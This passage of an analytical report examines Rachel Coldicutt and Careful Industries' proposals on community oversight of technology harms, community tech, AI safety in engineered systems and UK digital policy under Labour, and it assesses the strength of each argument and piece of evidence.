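There is no sign that the government or the lottery fund took up Coldicutt's proposal. The closest thing to it is the resilience team, but that team is part of the technical institute, and she had argued for a separate body.

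### The Gangs Violence Matrix

Coldicutt's main example of a harm that a community noticed first is the Gangs Violence Matrix, which the Metropolitan Police used to monitor young men they thought were at risk of joining gangs. The profiles drew on details such as nicknames and social media habits. Men on the list could face benefit sanctions, eviction, immigration enforcement and action over parking or a television licence, as well as more stop and search. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, called this the "Al Capone approach", after the gangster whom prosecutors finally convicted of tax evasion. The authorities took such action against groups of possible gang members, regardless of the risk each person posed.

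Amnesty International reported in May 2018 that 78 per cent of the people on the list were Black, while Black people were responsible for 27 per cent of serious youth crime. Gang violence is only one part of serious youth crime, so the gap between these percentages doesn't show exactly how biased the list was. The regulator's figures, which are harder to dismiss, show that 64 per cent of those listed were low risk and that 100 entries were for children under 16.

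Amnesty heard about the Matrix from Stafford Scott, a community activist in Tottenham, north London, who had listened to young men wrongly linked to gangs. The regulator censured the police in November 2018, and Coldicutt dates the system's closure to October 2022. She argued that without someone like Scott, the injustice might never have come to light.

An observatory could have caught the problem while the complaints were still separate. For example, a youth worker might report that the police keep stopping the same quiet teenager. Elsewhere in the borough, a housing adviser might have a client facing eviction over a son's supposed gang links, and a benefits adviser might have a client whose payments have stopped for no clear reason. Each of them would see only one unlucky family. An analyst who received all three reports could notice that they involved young Black men whom officials had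 linked to gangs, and ask whether the agencies were working from a shared list. The observatory would then conduct interviews and write an assessment for the regulator.

It is unclear how much time this would have saved, because Coldicutt doesn't say when Scott first heard the complaints. By her dates, the delay after the discovery was long, with almost four years between the regulator's enforcement notice and the closure.

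Her other case, the Post Office scandal, has the same problem. The Post Office wrongly accused branch managers of crimes because of errors in its Horizon computer system. Thirty victims met in 2009 and formed an alliance, but they didn't get the Post Office into court until 2017, and a public inquiry was still collecting evidence in 2024. By 2009 the signal was no longer weak, but the victims needed someone with power to act on it.

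Coldicutt could plausibly reply that ministers would have found a public body harder to ignore than 30 sub-postmasters, but her proposal gives it no power to demand documents or require an answer. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, a scholarly article, lists three conditions that allow the public to challenge AI companies: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information. The observatory would provide information and, through its grants, some help with organising, but it would do little to separate powers. Legally requiring departments and police forces to answer its reports within a fixed time would help, and a similar duty would have helped the People's Panel.

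### False alarms and missing voices

Coldicutt chose the Matrix and Horizon because they turned out to be serious, and the early warnings are obvious in hindsight. Community groups must also have had many worries that came to nothing, and she didn't count those.

Suppose, for illustration, that the observatory receives 1,000 signals in a year and ten of them point to serious harm. Its skilled staff pursue eight of those ten and wrongly pursue a tenth of the other 990. They would open 107 investigations, of which 99 would be false alarms. If regulators heard about all 107, they would soon stop listening.

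The essay doesn't discuss this, but the observatory's design suggests a reply. Most signals would get only a phone call or a comparison with other reports, and a few would get a full study. Catching another Horizon would justify ninety-nine wasted phone calls. This works as long as a signal leads to an enquiry rather than straight to a ban. The observatory could also record every signal it received, including the ones it dropped, and publish how many proved right. After a few years, this record would be better evidence than two famous cases.

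Another objection is that organised groups don't represent the public. A parents' campaign may be loud because its members have time and confidence, while people working nights have no group. Coldicutt partly answers this by defining civil society broadly enough to include book clubs and online support groups as well as charities. She also quotes Scott's account of advice from the campaigner Darcus Howe, who compared community work to an ambulance crew checking the quiet casualties first, because they may be in the most danger. This is a good principle, but the observatory's staff would have to find the people who aren't speaking up.

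Representation matters less for finding harms than for deciding what to do about them. Even one untypical sub-postmaster with a faulty terminal was enough to show that something might be wrong. But Coldicutt also wanted the observatory to propose policies for public benefit, which would mean choosing between people who want different things. A randomly selected panel has a better claim to make that choice than a collection of charities. The two methods would work well together, with the observatory finding the problem and a panel weighing the remedies.

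Her complaint about who sets the question would also apply to the observatory. Its staff would decide which signals to pursue and which groups to fund, and the department that promotes the technology industry would sponsor them.

### Community tech

An observatory would tell decision-makers what people were experiencing. Community tech would let people control some of the technology themselves. Coldicutt (2024) reports in *Tech for Today* that the network Promising Trouble and Power to Change had supported since 2021 grew to hundreds of organisations.

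One of Coldicutt's examples is Knowle West Media Centre, an arts and technology collective on a council-built estate in south Bristol, in one of the most deprived areas of England. It trained 30 local people to use digital design and fabrication tools, helped design and deliver two low-carbon homes, and started a community enterprise called We Can Make. Its chief executive, Carolyn Hassan, describes the aim as "value that sticks to a place", meaning that jobs, skills and ownership stay on the estate.

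These are real achievements, but they don't show that community ownership was the cause. To judge that, we would need to know what the homes cost, what the 30 trainees did next, and how a similar estate fared under an ordinary builder or council. Coldicutt offers no such comparison here or for Carbon Co-op, an energy co-operative in Greater Manchester whose members can control their heavy-use appliances through a dashboard. She says its main strength is that members trust it, which is plausible given that they own it.

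Somewhat better evidence comes from groups that adopted software another community had built. In a podcast from the ESRC Centre for Sociodigital Futures, Anna Dent, formerly of Promising Trouble, described a rural area in the South West where people who needed care at home couldn't find the self-employed carers living nearby. Residents first used paper and spreadsheets to match people with carers, then built their own platform, which other organisations and local authorities have since adopted. This adoption suggests that the platform is useful, but not that it works better than a commercial one.

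In the same discussion, Helen Manchester, a professor at the University of Bristol, said many voluntary groups were struggling to survive and had no capacity to think about technology. Her colleague Matt Dowse compared community tech to craft work, which is hard to scale. Practitioners quoted by Dias in *Exploring Realities and Options for Community Tech* saw lack of money as the biggest barrier. Community tech may therefore be hardest to build in the places that would gain most from it.

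Promising Trouble applied the idea to AI in a December 2023 paper, *Putting the lid on Pandora's Box: the role of community power in AI governance*. In *Tech for Today*, Coldicutt argued that community power is essential to fairer and more effective governance of technology, and pointed readers to the paper. Going from local ownership to AI governance is a large step, because being able to change their own dashboard gives members of an energy co-operative no say in how OpenAI trains a model or how a police force uses one.

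Community tech can more easily provide evidence. Dowse described residents who built air pollution sensors, fixed them to lampposts and used the readings to press their council to act. They chose what to measure and they own the data, so they didn't have to wait for the council to commission a survey.

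## What has its research found about AI's effects, and what does it want from UK policy?

Careful Industries studied AI in engineered systems for Lloyd's Register Foundation's Foresight Review to find out what has to be in place before organisations can adopt AI safely, now and in the near future. Because the subject was broad, it began by analysing more than 300 published sources, including peer-reviewed papers and news stories, on critical systems, the environment and workers' safety.

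The team first had to decide what "safe" meant, because people who work on AI don't share a definition. In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt described safe adoption as a process that requires a safe supply chain, safe deployment and safe operation for as long as the system is in use.

Most of the review's five findings are about things a technical test of the product would miss. Buyers often can't find out where a system's training data came from, how much hidden human work it relies on or how it affects the environment. Assurance checks, which give people grounds to trust a system, focus on the technology. They can overlook the mental strain of working beside robots, or the extra journeys people may take in self-driving cars, which would weaken the environmental case for those cars.

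The harms of AI fall mostly on people with little power over it, such as data labellers in poorer countries and communities near mines and data centres. Pressure to release products quickly can lead companies to neglect checks. Coldicutt thought global agreement on regulation was unlikely in the short term because the European Union, the United States and China regulate AI so differently. She expected industry standards and buyers' requirements to matter more.

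### What a buyer can't check

Suppose a water company buys software that analyses the sound of its pumps and warns engineers before one fails. The seller built the software on another firm's AI model. The water company can run the software on ten years of maintenance records and count how many breakdowns it would have predicted.

The company can't see which recordings were used to train the model. If they all came from a warm country, the software may misread a pump in a hard frost, and the company's own records may contain too few frosts to reveal the problem. The company also can't see whether people abroad are checking the doubtful alerts. If the seller stops paying them, the warnings could get worse without any change to the software. The company can't compare the environmental impact of two rival products, because the industry has no standard way to measure it. The seller may not know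 the answers either, if the model's developer keeps them secret.

Deployment and operation add further risks. Engineers may inspect the pumps less often once they trust the warnings, and the seller may update the model a year later, so the original test results no longer apply. This is why Coldicutt says safety emerges from the whole arrangement and can change when the arrangement does.

One of her remedies is a record of where each part of a system came from, including working conditions, environmental impacts and risk assessments. A single water company has little chance of getting this from a large AI developer, but the whole industry would have a better chance if it refused to buy systems without it.

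The other remedy is to build different systems. The team planned to study small models and narrow AI, which may be easier to check. The firm has changed how it uses the term "narrow AI". In 2023 Coldicutt and McGrath counted language models as narrow AI, but the review presents narrow AI as the alternative to the general-purpose AI that the big laboratories make.

Because a literature review takes no new measurements, it can show that researchers keep finding a problem, but not how common the problem is among products now on sale. Coldicutt also doesn't explain in her summary how the team chose its sources or weighed news stories against peer-reviewed papers. The final stage, planned for March to June 2026, was to include some new evidence, such as research with the Data Labelers Association on data workers' safety.

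The wide definition of safety is also harder to test. An engineer can measure how many pump failures the software catches, but no similar test can determine how little a seller can pay its labellers before the software counts as unsafe. Reliability and working conditions are worth studying together, because tired labellers make mistakes that the model then learns. But a buyer would learn more from separate results for reliability, working conditions and environmental damage than from one verdict on "safety".

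### Generative AI at work

In *FOMO is not a strategy*, Coldicutt (2024) described what her consultancy had seen of AI adoption that year, mainly in non-technical organisations. (FOMO is the fear of missing out.) A small group of people loved generative AI, but few organisations were redesigning whole systems around it. Most of the gains went to individuals, who saved a little time on dull or difficult tasks.

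She had a good explanation for why those gains didn't spread. Suppose an administrator uses a chatbot to write a weekly report in one hour instead of three. If she tells her manager, she may get more work for the same pay, or the manager may wonder whether the organisation needs her. So she keeps quiet, and the organisation sees no saving. Even if she shares her method, her colleagues may work differently, and someone would have to train them and check the results.

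These were impressions, and Coldicutt presented them as such. She said the set of organisations was relatively small, without giving a number, and admitted that her scepticism might lead her to look for flaws. She also wrote that every report on the subject is biased by a sales pitch or an ethical position. Her own firm had both, since it held an ethical position and was selling advice on AI.

AI systems can now do much more than the chatbots she was writing about. Agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, which goes beyond saving someone ten minutes on a report.

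Coldicutt's explanation for slow change inside organisations doesn't depend on the tools being weak, though. An organisation can buy the best agent on the market and still have messy data, a nervous administrator and colleagues who do things their own way. Her conclusion that organisations built on trust would probably see only marginal gains is less secure, because it rested partly on what the tools could do in 2024. She also said that logistics, software and accounting firms might be different, because they have more structured data and repeatable tasks.

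### Audiences and streets

*The Networked Shift*, which Careful Industries began at the end of 2022, examined how the creative industries might change over the next three to five years. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre and the creative technology programme MyWorld commissioned it. The study described audiences, creators and digitally skilled businesses as becoming more networked, and listed uncertainty about automation and a lack of diversity among the barriers to innovation. It was done quickly, just as ChatGPT was reaching the public, so it is more useful as a record of the industry's worries than as a forecast.

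The second, AI in the Street, was a project with the University of Warwick on AI in public places, including in traffic lights, lampposts and driverless cars. According to Warwick's *AI innovation missing the mark for local communities*, people felt that others were building AI around them and not for them. Officials and companies talked about savings and better services, while the public questioned whether the technology improved anything for them.

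Careful Industries' *Can Innovation Places Make Good Places to Live and Work?* draws on this work to criticise UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, for aiming to put Britain at the forefront of new technologies without explicitly considering the places where researchers test them. The firm wanted innovation funding to contribute directly to living standards. For a driverless car trial, that could mean judging the project partly by whether residents found it easier to get around.

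### Tech for Today

*Tech for Today – and for Tomorrow*, from February 2024, sets out the firm's policy programme most fully. It began in summer 2023 as a provocation for Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour leadership, so Coldicutt was writing for people who expected to govern soon.

Coldicutt's main argument was that Britain should get existing technology working for everyone before it bets on new inventions. She pointed to hospitals that had AI diagnostic tools alongside fax machines. Seven per cent of households had no internet access, and a quarter of businesses hadn't adopted basic information technology. A new government could act on these problems without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

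The paper made five main requests:

- Treat the internet as an essential utility, and make it affordable everywhere.
- Teach technology skills outside formal education, for instance in makerspaces (shared workshops with equipment such as 3D printers).
- Invest in community organisations that own or build technology, and give them steady funding so that they spend less time applying for grants.
- Help these organisations to share data and code, so that they don't each build the same thing.
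- Adopt one national vision for technology, with separate delivery plans for regions, towns and neighbourhoods.

Coldicutt also wanted regions to plan infrastructure and housing together. She cited three west London boroughs that had paused house building in 2022 because nearby data centres needed so much electricity. She argued that building more skills and technology in Britain would make the country less vulnerable to capture by Silicon Valley companies.

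The economic case is sensible. A new drug-discovery model doesn't help a shop that keeps its stock list on paper, and the country has many more shops than AI laboratories. But Coldicutt gave no costs and didn't say which request to fund first if money was short. The paper also listed as a weakness that half of British businesses had no plans to use AI, yet ten months later she was telling organisations to hold their nerve and buy no more Copilot licences. She can defend both positions, because she still recommended AI for jobs with good data, such as predicting when a bus will arrive, but the change shows how hard it is to argue for wide adoption and against hype at the same time.

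### Labour in office

Labour won the July 2024 election, and Coldicutt was hopeful at first. On the government's fifth day, she went to an AI conference held by the former prime minister Tony Blair's institute. In *I'm looking for a man in AI*, Coldicutt (2024) reported that Blair asked Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, why a government wouldn't put all its data in the cloud for a language model to analyse. Hassabis avoided the question. The new ministers sounded more careful. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, talked about the need for more MRI scanners. Coldicutt concluded that Blair's optimism did not match the government's "managed caution".

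By December 2024 Coldicutt was less sure. Pat McFadden, the cabinet minister responsible for reforming the state, said in a speech that government should think a bit more like a start-up, and gave Airbnb, WhatsApp and Spotify as examples. In *Words Matter*, Coldicutt (2024) replied that companies grow by picking winners and losers, while a public service has to look after everyone. The NHS can't ignore people who are expensive to serve, as a start-up can. She also mentioned a benefits department system that showed "statistically significant" bias in choosing whom to investigate for fraud.

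Coldicutt objected mostly to McFadden's language. She did not object to his plan for small teams that test an idea and learn from it, and she accepted that experienced people in digital government liked it. The biased fraud system already existed when he spoke, so it shows that mistakes in public services can be serious, but not that talk of start-ups causes them.

In January 2025 the government backed rapid adoption of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) proposed "ramping up AI adoption across the UK" to increase growth, create jobs and improve daily life. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in his foreword to the department's response, published the same day. He argued that it was already preventing illness in the NHS, creating companies and helping scientists.

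If an AI tool detects a disease earlier, delaying its use harms patients, and that harm is easy to miss because nobody can name the people the tool would have helped. Growth would also help pay for the broadband and training that Coldicutt wanted. The government promised to protect people, particularly marginalised groups, from the most significant risks without blocking AI's potential.

Coldicutt said on social media that day that money linked the various parts of the announcement, according to Cambridge Town Owl's *Does anyone know where to start* (2025), a post on a local politics blog. That is true, but it isn't much of an objection to a plan for economic growth. She made a better objection after the AI summit in Paris the next month. In an article for the London School of Economics, quoted in Careful Industries' *Noticings 13* (2025), she described the British approach as "a plan in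 which AI happens to the people of the UK". The companies rich enough to invest would make the decisions, and everyone else would have to live with the results.

In *The digital disconnect*, Coldicutt (2025) developed this into a criticism of how the government was organised. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had called his an "economic department", and she wrote that it had no remit to deal with social inequality or new harms from technology. A £1.5 billion programme for 75 deprived areas had a long list of powers, but the only technology on the list was green technology. The programme had no connection to the AI Growth Zones, the areas the government was choosing for new data centres. She wanted it to support local organisations that teach skills and help residents start projects.

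Coldicutt used St Pancras and Somers Town in London as evidence that growth doesn't automatically spread to nearby residents. The ward is home to Google DeepMind, Meta and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre, but has the lowest median household income in the borough of Camden. This suggests that having such organisations nearby isn't enough to make an area prosperous, but she gave no figures from before they arrived, so the comparison can't show whether they helped or hurt.

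Others have made similar complaints about the influence of technology companies. *On big tech, good regulation helps good growth*, a 2026 opinion article in LabourList, attributed the government's caution towards Silicon Valley to a fear of losing investment. It noted that the competition regulator had faced funding cuts and sudden changes of senior staff. By then, Coldicutt's newsletters had moved on to AI in daily life, and those published between April and June 2026 covered deskilling, the spread of form-filling, and whether decision makers would give up language models that made them feel stupid.

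### Which requests has the government met?

The clearest progress is on broadband coverage. Bryant (2025), in *Sir Chris Bryant speech at TMT World Congress 2025*, said that more than 85 per cent of homes and businesses could get gigabit-capable broadband, up from 10 per cent in 2019, and that companies were investing £40 billion to reach everyone by 2030. Much of that rise came before Labour took office. Coldicutt had asked for affordable broadband, and wider coverage doesn't help a family that can't afford the bill. Bryant (2025), in *Sir Chris Bryant speech at London Tech Week 2025*, said that 1.6 million people were living largely offline.

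In the same speech, Bryant praised a training hub in a community centre in Newham, east London, where a woman who had never used a laptop learned to look for work online. The hub is the kind of place *Tech for Today* proposed, but it is one example rather than a national programme. Coldicutt wrote that October that the technology department's work on digital exclusion consisted mostly of recycling companies' old computers.

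Ministers also moved towards community ownership with a bill that would expand communities' right to buy local assets, which could help residents save a pub but wouldn't give them any technology. The Action Plan is a kind of national vision, but it starts with AI and investors, whereas Coldicutt wanted to start with neighbourhoods. The government did most where her requests matched its existing plans for infrastructure and growth, and least on giving communities control of technology.

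### The Society for Hopeful Technologists

In February 2025, while ministers were courting technology companies and Elon Musk had a prominent role in the American government, Coldicutt suggested in her newsletter that progressive technologists in Britain might need a union. Hundreds of people emailed her. She found and joined an existing union, United Technologists and Allied Workers, and decided that there was more of a gap for a professional body. *Help Design the Society for Hopeful Technologists* (Coldicutt, 2025) describes this body as representing people who make and use technology but don't want to spread "extractive platform capitalism".

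Coldicutt used a survey to help design the new Society for Hopeful Technologists. It ran in April and May 2025 and drew 522 technologists based in the UK, skewed towards government, charities, health and education. The society's *Survey Results* (2025) reports that 75 per cent thought leading voices in technology didn't represent their ambitions and concerns. Only 15 per cent felt "unequivocally able" to raise concerns about technology's social, political and environmental effects.

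A higher figure has since replaced the 75 per cent. In the abstract for a 2026 talk, Nexer Digital's *Why the world needs hopeful technologists*, Coldicutt wrote that 98 per cent of UK tech workers in the survey didn't feel represented. Co-operatives UK's directory entry, *Society for Hopeful Technologists*, gives the same number. The higher figure may include people who felt partly represented, but neither source explains the change, so 75 per cent remains the better figure until someone does.

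The directory entry also says that 15 per cent of people felt safe raising concerns, but the survey figure was for people who felt able to raise them. The main barriers in the survey were a lack of organised ways to engage and a lack of know-how, rather than fear.

In her newsletter, Coldicutt invited readers to take the survey if they agreed that such a body was needed and wanted to join it. The 90 per cent support is therefore unsurprising, and neither percentage describes British technology workers in general. The answers are more useful as a guide to what likely members wanted. More than 85 per cent supported putting forward a professional view on technology, promoting a progressive vision and responding to government consultations, but only 62 per cent wanted the society to create professional standards.

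That preference limits what the society can do for a worker who objects to a project. In professions with binding standards, an engineer can refuse to approve an unsafe design and cite a rule that the employer must also follow. A software developer with only an advocacy group to turn to can get advice and support, but her manager can still launch the product.

The Society for Hopeful Technologists has grown since the survey. Nine volunteers, including Coldicutt, met at the end of August 2025 to plan it. The society's *Hopeful Actions* (2025) reported that its newsletter had 628 readers that September, when the group had not yet chosen a legal form. In October the society published a draft charter and announced its first events. By August 2026 it had joined Co-operatives UK, the national body for co-operatives, and claimed more than 800 members.
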